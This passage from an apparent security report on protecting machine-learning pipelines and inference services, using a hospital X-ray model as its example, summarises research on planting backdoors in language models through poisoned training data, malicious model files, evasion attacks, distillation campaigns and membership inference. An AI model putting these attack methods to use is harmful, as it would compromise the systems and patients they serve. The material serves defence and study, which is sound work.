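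The state service comes third. The hospital has no particular reason to expect a level 4 operation, but the state service stays on the list because the hospital's mission involves life safety. Much of the early work is the same, because a state would probably come in through the contractor or the maintainer, and better controls on those two routes make its operation harder.

If the hospital later sells access to other clinics, the ranking changes immediately. Paying customers become the most likely to copy the model or test whether a particular patient was in its training data, and the hospital has to consider them both individually and in groups.

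## Attack surfaces in training data, model files and build pipelines

The labelling contractor and the package maintainer came first in the hospital's ranking, and both can do damage before the model is used on any new patient. Attackers like them can get in through the training data, the model files a team downloads or stores, and the software that turns data into a model. Zero-trust checks apply at each of these points, but they mostly establish who supplied something and whether anyone has changed it since. An attacker who is the authorised supplier, or who tampers with something before it is supplied, passes these checks.

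### Poisoned training data

Availability poisoning makes a model worse at its whole task. If the contractor assigned labels at random, the finished classifier would miss tumours and flag healthy lungs. Validation would probably reveal this, because accuracy on the held-out images would drop. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only for particular inputs. The contractor might mislabel only one rare kind of tumour, which validation would catch only if the held-out set contained enough examples of it. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer only when the input contains a trigger. If the trigger is a small mark in the corner of an image and no held-out image has that mark, the poisoned model can score as well as a clean one.

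The check at data ingestion passes all of these because the labels did come from the contractor's account. Least privilege helps more than authentication here. If each contractor can label only the images assigned to them, a dishonest contractor can affect only that share of the data. Experiments are needed to determine how small that share must be, and the findings for language models changed in 2025.

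### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker had to poison as a percentage of the training data. Developers train large models on more text than small ones, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of it would have to plant far more text to reach a large model, and scale seemed to offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

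They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

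In tests by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, a score for how unpredictable text is, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 marks a noticeable breakdown, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents finished training with rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

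The same pattern held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. This result matters more to most organisations than the main one, because few train a language model from scratch and many fine-tune one on their own records.

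Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it without further training, but it is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Other behaviours may need more or fewer than 250 documents, so a team should not treat that number as a safety threshold.

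### What the 2026 studies add

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command the attacker had chosen.

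One version of the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in an ordinary request. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Another version was a rare string that the attacker has to plant where the agent will read it, and with this trigger the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as models trained on clean data.

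The 92.7% figure is for an attacker with 32 tries and about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Still, the backdoor survived three stages of later training, so such training can't be relied on to remove it. The poisoned documents also read as ordinary prose, which makes them hard to filter out. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling where training data comes from, but they consider it more practical to restrict the agent by running it in an isolated environment with least privilege and having a person confirm risky commands.

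An outsider's text also has to reach the training data in the first place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for automated comments on public web pages, and simulated the process so as not to post anything harmful. They sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a page picked at random:

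0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. However, the 250 figure comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, and the inserted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so it would probably take many more than 250 comments to have the same effect. Text in online adverts did not appear in the extracted text at all.

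Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the bias, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours, measured them differently and used different amounts of poison, so neither trend can safely be extrapolated to a commercial model many times larger.

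A zero-trust team's ingestion check can confirm that a web archive arrived unaltered from the organisation that runs it, but it provides no information about the millions of people who wrote the pages. Poisoning a retrieval store or an agent's memory is even easier, and this report returns to it when discussing prompt injection.

### Lists of links and shared training

Some public datasets contain only web addresses, and each team that uses one downloads the content itself. Anyone who controls an address, for instance after buying a lapsed domain, can change the content after the dataset is compiled. Researchers call this split-view poisoning. LAION-400M is one such list, with about 400 million captioned images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites earlier work estimating that poisoning 0.01% of them, or about 40,000 images, would cost roughly $60.

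An integrity check stops this attack, provided the people who compiled the image list recorded a hash of every image at the time. The downloader can then reject any replaced image because its hash no longer matches. It also rejects images that an honest site owner has merely resized, so strict matching loses some good data. That loss is probably acceptable for most training sets.

Federated learning lets several organizations train one model without pooling their data. Five hospitals, for example, could each train on their own X-rays and send the resulting changes to the model, called an update, to a central server that combines them. Zero-trust controls can authenticate each hospital and protect its update in transit. But an attacker inside one hospital's systems can send a poisoned update under that hospital's valid credential, and the server can't check the update against the X-rays because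 it never receives them.

The server can compare the updates and discount any that differ sharply from the rest. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is unreliable. Hospitals with different patients and scanners send different updates even when all are honest, so a malicious update may not stand out. Strong identity checks work better against a Sybil attack, in which one participant poses as many to gain influence. If the server admits only five known hospitals, an attacker can't simply register fifty more.

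### Model files that run code

Many teams download a trained model instead of making one. Some common model file formats contain both the model's numbers and instructions for rebuilding it in memory. The best-known is Pickle, a Python format that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses in several of its ways of saving models. A Pickle file can specify which functions Python calls as it loads the file, so its author can run code on the computer of whoever opens it. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) note in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that this is part of how the format works, and Pickle's documentation warns against loading untrusted files. The code runs with the permissions of the job that loads the file, which at the hospital may include access to every labelled image.

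Safer formats have had vulnerabilities too. Keras, another popular library, has a newer file format that users assumed was safe, and a "safe mode" that restricts what a file can do when loaded. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-1550, that let a file in this format run code even with safe mode on. The file exploited the way Keras looks up and assembles the parts of a model, and stored no code in the old sense. Digregorio and colleagues tested five more Keras vulnerabilities from 2025, one of which let a file switch safe mode off. Three of the five allowed every attack they tried, including stealing a file and opening remote access to the machine.

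Scanners that look for known attack patterns lag behind new attacks. Hugging Face added detection rules for CVE-2025-1550 after its disclosure, but other scanners on the site still missed it weeks later. A signature check at the model registry will not catch a malicious file that the team downloaded and then signed.

Digregorio and colleagues propose monitoring what a model file does when it is loaded. Loading normally involves a small, predictable set of actions, such as reading the file and reserving memory. They ran about 1,600 harmless models and compiled lists of permitted actions for three libraries, with only 27 distinct entries in total. Their tool, RE-MOAT, runs a model in a test environment and reports any action not on the relevant library's list, such as a network connection during loading.

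The tool detected all 31 sample attacks, four of which used a weakness that was not yet public. Digregorio and colleagues then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. The tool flagged 23, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Having no false alarms in so large a sample is impressive, but we don't know how many malicious files the tool missed, because nobody inspected the other 77,951. The researchers had also excluded 10,815 files that needed extra software to run.

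RE-MOAT was compared with PickleBall, an earlier tool for Pickle files, on 334 files that an earlier study had labelled. Under those labels, with one correction, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files, or 26%. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled those 21 as harmless, because 18 of them only print a message and the other three never carry out an attack. Under the new labels, RE-MOAT missed none. That perfect score depends on the relabelling, which is reasonable for a tool that protects the host computer. PickleBall missed nothing under either set of labels but wrongly flagged between 20% and 27% of the harmless files.

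Digregorio and colleagues do not claim that their tool catches an attacker who adapts to it, for example with a file that runs harmlessly whenever it detects monitoring. The tool looks only for harm to the computer, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would pass, since giving a wrong diagnosis requires no unusual action on the machine. Least privilege partly addresses the first weakness. If the hospital first loads an unknown file on a machine with no credentials, patient data or network connection, code that escapes detection has little to steal.

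### Packages and build runners

The hospital's training job runs a lot of software that nobody at the hospital wrote. It installs packages from public sources, often automatically, on a build runner, which is a machine that assembles and tests software whenever someone changes it. Any code the job installs runs under the job's credential.

In March 2025, attackers took control of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's automated build service that more than 23,000 code repositories used. They added code that copied passwords and access keys from the build machine's memory into the build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. They also moved the add-on's existing version labels to the altered code, so projects that used those labels received it without changing anything themselves. All of these repositories were exposed, but far fewer are known to have leaked secrets.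 The attack was not specific to machine learning, but the keys on an ML team's build machine may give access to the team's data store and model registry.

*Zero Trust for AI Systems* cites the backdoor in xz-utils, a set of compression tools, as another compromise of software that AI projects commonly depend on. In both cases the victims' build systems were doing authorised work with valid credentials, so an access check would not have blocked it.

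A project can protect itself against moved version labels by requesting the exact hash of the code it wants, a practice called pinning. If someone then moves the label, the project still receives the old code. Pinning does not help if the code was already malicious when the team chose it. It also delays security fixes, because somebody has to review and approve each new hash. Short-lived keys limit the damage from theft. If the runner holds a key that can read one dataset for one hour, a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it because it has expired.

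### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

Hashes, signatures and provenance records are the main tools for checking everything discussed so far. For the hospital's X-ray model, they work in the following order.

1. The hospital computes a hash of the dataset.
2. It signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact hash.
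3. The training job checks the signature and the hash before it reads the data. When it finishes, it hashes the new model.
4. The job writes a provenance record that names the dataset, the training code and the model by their hashes and describes the machine and settings it used. It signs the record.
5. Before the model goes live, the deployment check compares the file with its hash, verifies the signatures and follows the records back to the dataset.

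The hash alone is not enough, because an attacker who can replace a model can often replace the hash stored beside it. The signature prevents this unless the attacker has the key. Campbell therefore recommends keeping signing keys in dedicated hardware and checking at every load that the signature is valid and the key's certificate has not been revoked. For very large datasets, he suggests Merkle trees, which combine the hashes of many pieces into one. When a few records change, the team recomputes only the hashes that depend on them.

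Software engineers already have open tools for parts of this process. SLSA is a set of guidelines with a format for recording how software was built. The in-toto framework checks that the expected parties carried out each step in the expected order, and Sigstore provides signing credentials and a public log of signatures.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several such tools into a system that covers the whole life of a model. It runs each pipeline inside a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operator and can sign a statement about what is running. Software beside the pipeline hashes everything that enters and leaves, and produces a signed record of each step. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain. They go into a log that accepts additions but reveals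 any later alteration.

When the next pipeline receives a model, a verification service compares the signatures and hashes with known good values, then confirms that the recorded steps ran as expected, and finally traces the chain as far back as its policy requires. If a cloud provider skipped a training step or a model-sharing site substituted another file, one of these checks should fail.

### Whom Atlas has to trust

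Atlas is designed for settings where cloud providers, model-sharing sites and the producers of data and models may all be dishonest. But Spoczynski and colleagues assume that log operators, verifiers and model users are honest. They also assume that the hardware and cryptography have no known flaws, and that the organisations involved manage their keys, networks and access rules well.

If these assumptions fail, someone who controls the log service could register the hash of a tampered model as the known good value, and every later check would pass. A team that adopts Atlas should therefore mark the log, the verification service and the key store as targets on its map. Spoczynski and colleagues leave out physical attacks on the hardware, attacks that read secrets from a processor's side effects, and attacks through a model's query interface.

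Atlas also protects data only from the moment someone first hashes it. Its records could expose a cloud provider that poisoned the data later, one of the threats Spoczynski and colleagues consider, but not a contractor who altered the labels before the first hash.

The evidence for Atlas comes from a prototype that Spoczynski and colleagues, all at Intel Labs, built on Intel hardware and used to fine-tune two fairly small language models. In preliminary tests, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%. They base their security analysis on the design and report no attempt to break the system. They also say that support for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, is incomplete. Campbell's worked example from 2026 includes graphics processors that can attest their own state, so this gap may be closing.

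### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the components of a product. Campbell proposes that one for an AI model should contain at least the following:

- an identifier, a version and a hash of the weights and architecture
- a link to the records of where the training data came from
- the machine-learning libraries and other packages, with their versions and known vulnerabilities
- the identity of the signing key, with the time and the algorithm of the signature
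- links to the provenance records of the build

He adds a separate inventory of cryptographic components, listing their algorithms, key sizes and expiry dates, mainly so organisations can find and replace weak ones.

These lists help teams respond to an attack, but they don't prevent one. When news of a compromised package breaks, a team with complete lists can find every affected model in minutes instead of examining each one separately. If a data supplier reports a breach, the link to the training records lets the team trace affected models in the same way. The lists depend on producers reporting components accurately, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect some to omit or misstate them on purpose. According to Campbell, the main machine-learning libraries also don't yet fully support these lists, so staff or extra tools have to fill the gaps.

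### What the two integrity scores measure

Campbell's Dataset Authenticity Index is the share of a dataset's segments that match their signed hashes. He wants any value below 1.0 to trigger an investigation "proportional to the deviation". Experiments on poisoning suggest that this is a poor rule, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the dataset.

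The training data for their largest model contains about 260 billion tokens. Suppose an attacker inserts 250 poisoned documents after the team has signed it. If every document is its own segment and all are of similar length, there are about 155 million segments and the index falls to 0.9999984, which a dashboard that rounds to four decimal places would display as 1.0000. If the team had cut the data into 1,000 segments, the index would be 0.999 if the attacker put all the poisoned documents into one segment. If the attacker scattered them at random, they would land in about 221 segments and the index would fall to about 0.78.

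The danger is similar in each case, but the score varies with how the team divided the data and where the attacker put the documents. A team should fully investigate any score below 1.0. If the attacker had planted the documents before the team signed the data, the score would be exactly 1.0 no matter how the team divided the data.

The Model Integrity Score multiplies three checks:

MIS = V(W, H_W) × V(A, H_A) × V(C, H_C)

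W is the weights, A the architecture settings and C the cryptographic inventory, and V is again 1 if an item matches its signed hash H and 0 if it does not. A product suits the problem better than an average because one failed check makes the whole score 0. But the formula leaves out several things that affect behaviour, including the machine-learning library, any adapters and the output-filtering rules. Campbell's worked example signs the adapters and configuration files separately, so a team that uses the score should add those checks to the product.

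The table applies both scores to events at the hospital.

| Event | Dataset Authenticity Index | Model Integrity Score |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor mislabels images before the hospital signs the dataset | 1.0 | 1 |
| Someone edits labels in one of 1,000 segments after signing | 0.999 | 1 |
| A tampered library plants a backdoor during training, before the hospital signs the model | 1.0 | 1 |
| Someone replaces the weights in the registry after signing | 1.0 | 0 |
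| Someone changes the rules that filter the model's outputs | 1.0 | 1 |

Both scores reliably detect changes to the items they cover between signing and the latest check. For example, they detect when an employee edits an approved dataset, a storage fault corrupts a file, a website replaces a listed image, or a team deploys the wrong version by mistake. These incidents are common enough to justify the effort. The index also identifies which segment changed.

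The hospital can widen that range by signing earlier. If X-ray machines sign each image as it is captured, any later change to the image will invalidate the signature. This would expose a clean-label attack, unless the attacker controls the machine. Labels are harder to protect, because the contractor creates them and an early signature would only confirm that they came from the contractor. Having each labeller sign their own batch is still useful, because if a doctor later finds false labels, the hospital can identify everything that labeller produced, remove it and retrain the model.

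## Attack surfaces of a running inference service

If the hospital sells access to its X-ray model, every clinic that buys an account can query the model, and many attacks on a deployed model require only query access. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker with query access can search for inputs that fool a model, waste its computing power, and run the privacy attacks that don't depend on inside knowledge. A policy engine that admits such a customer is working correctly, because the customer is authorized to send queries.

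Attackers can also break into the service's software and hardware in more familiar ways. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) write that such intrusions are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model if the attacker already has some access to the system. A paying customer usually has no such access, so a team has to plan for both kinds of attack.

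The table covers the attacks that arrive as ordinary requests. Segmentation means dividing a network or service into parts that can reach one another only through a check.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gets | Authentication | Rate limits | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Query access, or control of what a camera or scanner sees | A wrong answer on a chosen input | Names the sender, who may be innocent | Slow the search for a working input | No effect |
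| Copying the model | Query access | A model that behaves like the original | Ties requests to accounts, but not to the people behind them | Raise the number of accounts needed | No effect |
| Membership inference | Query access and a record to test | Whether the record was in the training data | Deters customers who fear being traced | Little effect, since a few queries may do | No effect |
| Training data extraction | Query access | Text or images from the training set | Same as above | Slow collection in bulk | No effect, because the model itself reveals the data |
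| Resource exhaustion | Query access or a stolen key | A slow service or a large bill for someone else | Shows which account to cut off | Work well if they count computing effort | Stops one customer from using up another's capacity |

### Evasion

An evasion attack alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, often without any change a person would notice. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the alteration directly. Smith and Ingram describe the best-known method, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which in symbols is:

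x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss, and ε is the size of the change. Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the model's score. Suppose a model computes its score by adding up 50,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.001 in size. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by about 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5. That could turn "tumour" into "healthy", even though each pixel changed by only 1% of its range. Real networks are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness.

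A customer without the weights can search by trial and error for an alteration to an image that fools the model. One technique, the Hop-Skip-Jump attack, repeatedly estimates where the model's answer flips from one label to another. It needs only the labels, so hiding the confidence scores slows the search but doesn't stop it. The search produces many nearly identical images, which the operator can look for. An attacker who has already copied the model can avoid leaving this trail by searching on the copy and sending only the finished image, since alterations that fool a copy often fool the original too.

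Some evasion attacks don't require the attacker to have an account. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. The camera that photographs such a sign is the authenticated requester, and its image of the sign is accurate. Requiring X-rays to be signed at capture doesn't stop a dishonest clinic from altering an image before signing it with its own key.

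How seriously to take evasion depends on who gains from a wrong answer. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from academic papers may fail in real conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no proof of security exists for the machine-learning algorithms in common use, so a defence that works today may fail against the next method. For the hospital, a doctor who reads each X-ray independently is probably better protection than any filter on the images.

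### Copying a model through its outputs

A customer can copy a model by sending it many inputs and training a second model on the outputs, as Duddu and colleagues did with a small image classifier. Developers of language models call this training method distillation and regularly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it becomes an attack when a competitor does it without permission.

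Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

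These are one company's figures about its competitors, and Anthropic uses the same post to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It attributes the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI later made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and includes OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models among the targets. The agencies may be relying partly on evidence from the AI companies, so their advisory is only partial confirmation.

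### Why a limit per account doesn't limit the total

Suppose an attacker uses N accounts over a whole campaign. Each may send L requests a day and lasts d days before the operator bans it. Then:

total requests ≤ N × L × d

The operator sets L and can shorten d by detecting abuse sooner, but the attacker chooses N, the number of accounts. Lowering L therefore does not cap the total unless something else limits N.

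The February figures of 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 667 per account. With a lifetime limit of 100 exchanges per account, the same campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts. Anthropic reported in February that a single proxy network, which resells access to AI models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. By October, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, the company was describing networks that controlled hundreds of thousands. Attackers could therefore have gotten around a lifetime limit of 100, while an honest developer might use it up in a day.

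Anthropic has since released counts for other campaigns. The counts in the table come from Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The last column shows exchanges per account per day.

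| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 (Uren) | over 25,000 | 28.8 million | about 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day between May and July 2026 (The Straits Times) | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days (Infobae) | 273 | 770,609 | about 282 |
| Moonshot, ten days (Infobae) | 5,380 | about 300,000 | about 6 |

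The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so they shouldn't be added. A limit of 50 exchanges per account per day would have sharply cut Zhipu's traffic and Alibaba's traffic on its busiest day. It would not have affected Moonshot's accounts if they shared the work evenly, because each would have sent only six requests a day, as a light user might. Some accounts may have been much busier than the average, but an attacker who knows the limit can spread the traffic across accounts to stay below it.

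Limits still raise the attacker's costs. If an account costs c to obtain, allows L exchanges a day and lasts d days, the attacker spends at least c ÷ (L × d) on accounts per exchange. Halving the limit doubles this minimum, and faster bans also raise it by reducing d. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic now sometimes bans accounts in less than two hours. An account that would otherwise last 30 days then yields at most one day's quota, and the attacker needs 30 times as many accounts.

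Stricter identity checks should raise c, but Uren describes a grey market that has adapted to them. Sellers register accounts in bulk and supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents. If a check requires a real person, they travel to low-income countries to recruit one. Chinese users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because sellers exploit free sign-up credits. Sellers also subsidize access by selling logs of their customers' requests and the answers to model makers. A company that buys those logs can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request, so its name appears in no access record. The logged requests come from people with ordinary questions.

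Moonshot's traffic was hard to recognise for a similar reason. According to Infobae, Anthropic accuses the company of secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its Kimi model's. Questions from thousands of real customers don't resemble the highly repetitive prompts on a few valuable topics that Anthropic had listed in February as the mark of a distillation attack.

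An operator therefore has to count usage across accounts. It can group accounts that share payment details, network addresses or timing, and set a limit for each group. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend comparing activity across model providers and cloud platforms, because the attackers spread their traffic and switch routes automatically when one provider blocks them. The agencies further suggest subtly worsening the answers to suspected distillers. This is risky for a service like the hospital's, where a wrongly suspected clinic would receive worse diagnoses without knowing it. The advisory also reports that the attackers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

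Restricting what the answers reveal may do more to prevent distillation than restricting accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic said new measures had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers extract, as reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company blocks attempts to obtain the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, and claims to block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests by mistake. The 90% to 99% reduction doesn't measure how much less anyone can learn from the ordinary answers, which customers still have to receive. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic also concedes that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

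### Learning about the training data

Membership inference can expose private facts about a patient. If a hospital trained a model only on lung cancer patients, learning that someone's X-ray was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis. In the usual method, as Smith and Ingram explain, the attacker submits a record and checks the confidence score, because models often give higher scores to records they were trained on. In the simplest version, the attacker chooses a threshold and guesses that any record scoring above it was in the training set.

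Even a weak version of this attack can be harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that the test flags 60% of people who were in the training set and 5% of those who weren't. An attacker who tries it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the set, gets 60 correct flags and 495 false ones. Only 11% of the flags are right, so the test is nearly useless for searching a population. It is much better at confirming a suspicion about one person, such as a neighbour or employee. If the attacker already thinks there's an even chance that this person was in the set, a flag raises that chance to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%.

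An attacker may need only one request to confirm a suspicion, and no practical rate limit would prevent that. Authentication leaves a log entry, but a clinic has a legitimate reason to submit any patient's X-ray. Returning only a label hides the confidence score, which is the most direct signal, but an attacker with more queries can estimate it from how easily small changes to the image flip the label.

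Other attacks recover the training data itself. Smith and Ingram cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model, and a 2020 attack with much clearer results. Language models can also repeat passages of their training text. Vassilev and colleagues stress that encrypting the data and parameters during training doesn't prevent these attacks, because they use the finished model's outputs. Segmentation doesn't prevent them either. The hospital can cut its image store off from the internet, but anyone with an account can still query a model trained on those images.

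The more effective defences come before deployment. A team can remove duplicates and unnecessary personal details from the training data. It can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. If disclosing a record to any customer would be unacceptable, the safest choice is to keep it out of training.

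### Exhausting computing power or a budget

Vassilev and colleagues use the term energy-latency attack for inputs that make a model consume unusual amounts of energy or time. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on image and language models using only query access. Language models are especially exposed because each extra token of output requires more computation.

A limit on the number of requests only partly limits the work a service does. Suppose a customer may send 60 requests a minute. If each answer is 50 tokens long, the service generates 3,000 tokens a minute. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long, it generates 600,000, or 200 times as many. The operator should count input and output tokens, set a maximum length for each answer and stop any request that runs too long. Any further model calls an agent makes to complete a task should count against the original request.

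Segmentation helps more here than with the other attacks in this group. If the hospital reserves some machines for its own emergency department, a clinic that floods the service can't delay urgent cases. Smith and Ingram point out that an attacker may only want to slow a system down or flood its output with false alarms. In a hospital, either could delay treatment without anyone stealing data.

A thief with a stolen key can also run up a bill in the owner's name. A spending cap limits the loss, but with a hard monthly cap, a thief who spends it all on the first day shuts the owner out for the rest of the month. Smaller daily caps, with an alert before each is reached, give staff time to replace the key.

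### Flaws in the serving software

The software between the gateway and the model loads the model file, reads requests, runs the calculation and returns the result. A flaw in this software can let an attacker run code with the service's permissions, after which the gateway's checks no longer matter.

An inference server can be attacked when it loads a model file. Some of the 2025 Keras flaws that Digregorio and colleagues tested let a malicious model file run code, and an inference server that uses Keras opens model files just as a training job does. Updating Keras doesn't remove every such risk. Smith and Ingram describe a downgrade attack in which a current version of Keras falls back on older, vulnerable code because the model file is marked as coming from an old version. TensorFlow has a similar problem with files for older systems. An operator can refuse old formats at the model registry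 and convert the few models that need them on an isolated machine.

Software that acts on a model's output is another weak point. LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other programs, once had a mathematics component that ran the model's text as Python code. Anyone who could influence that text could run commands on the server. If a website displays a model's answer without treating it as untrusted text, a script in the answer may also run in another user's browser. In both cases, the original request would pass authentication. The remedy, long-standing advice in web security, is to treat the output as untrusted input.

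Smith and Ingram also draw attention to quantisation, which many teams regard as routine. Before deployment, engineers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Researchers have built models in which this conversion activates harmful behaviour. A team that evaluates and signs the full-precision model before converting it has not tested the model it deploys. It should evaluate and sign the converted file.

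Segmentation and least privilege matter most once one of these flaws has let an attacker in. The hospital's inference service needs to read one model and answer requests from the gateway. It doesn't need write access to the registry, any access to the training images, or an open connection to the internet. Without that access, an attacker who takes over the service can still read its current requests and perhaps the model's weights, but has to find another flaw to get further.

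### Leaks between customers

Serving many customers on the same machines saves operators money but can leak information through timing. Language model servers often store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which makes the response faster. If two customers share this cache, one can send a guessed beginning and time the response to find out whether the other recently sent the same text.

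The attack is dangerous because it lets an attacker guess text in stages. Suppose a medical form begins with five fields, each with 100 possible values. Guessing all five together could take 100⁵, or 10 billion, attempts, but 500 are enough if a faster answer confirms each field separately. Real caches are harder to read because they store text in blocks and discard old entries, and because network delays vary. Still, the attack would appear to the policy engine as permitted questions from an authorised customer, and neither customer's data would cross a boundary that the gateway monitors.

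The operator can give each customer a separate cache, which removes this leak but gives up the savings from sharing between customers. As a compromise, it can share the cache only for text that isn't secret, such as its standing instructions. The operator should also clear memory on graphics processors before another customer's job uses it. A team that buys a hosted service should ask which caches and processors it shares with other customers, because it can't tell from its own gateway logs.

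### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights gives an attacker an exact copy of the model, whereas distillation produces an imitation. The attacker can also run white-box attacks on the copy without querying the operator's service. The weights may be in the registry, in backups, in transit between machines and in the memory of every server that runs the model. Encryption protects stored files and network traffic, but an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into memory to use them, and an administrator or an intruder with the same rights can read them there.

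A large model's size gives it some protection against theft. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. An inference service mainly sends out text, so the operator of a modest service could limit outgoing traffic to a gigabyte a day, and copying the weights out would then take 140 days. Unlike a per-account limit, this one covers all traffic leaving the service, so a thief can't get around it by opening more accounts. It does little to protect a small X-ray model of 100 megabytes, which would fit within a day's allowance, and it doesn't cover backups or stolen disks.

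An operator can protect the weights in memory by running the model in a trusted execution environment, the type of isolated area of a processor that Spoczynski and colleagues use in Atlas. *TEE.fail*, a project page from the Georgia Institute of Technology, explains that current versions from Intel, AMD and Nvidia aim to protect entire virtual machines or graphics processors. This is meant to let customers use a remote server without trusting its operator.

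### How remote attestation works

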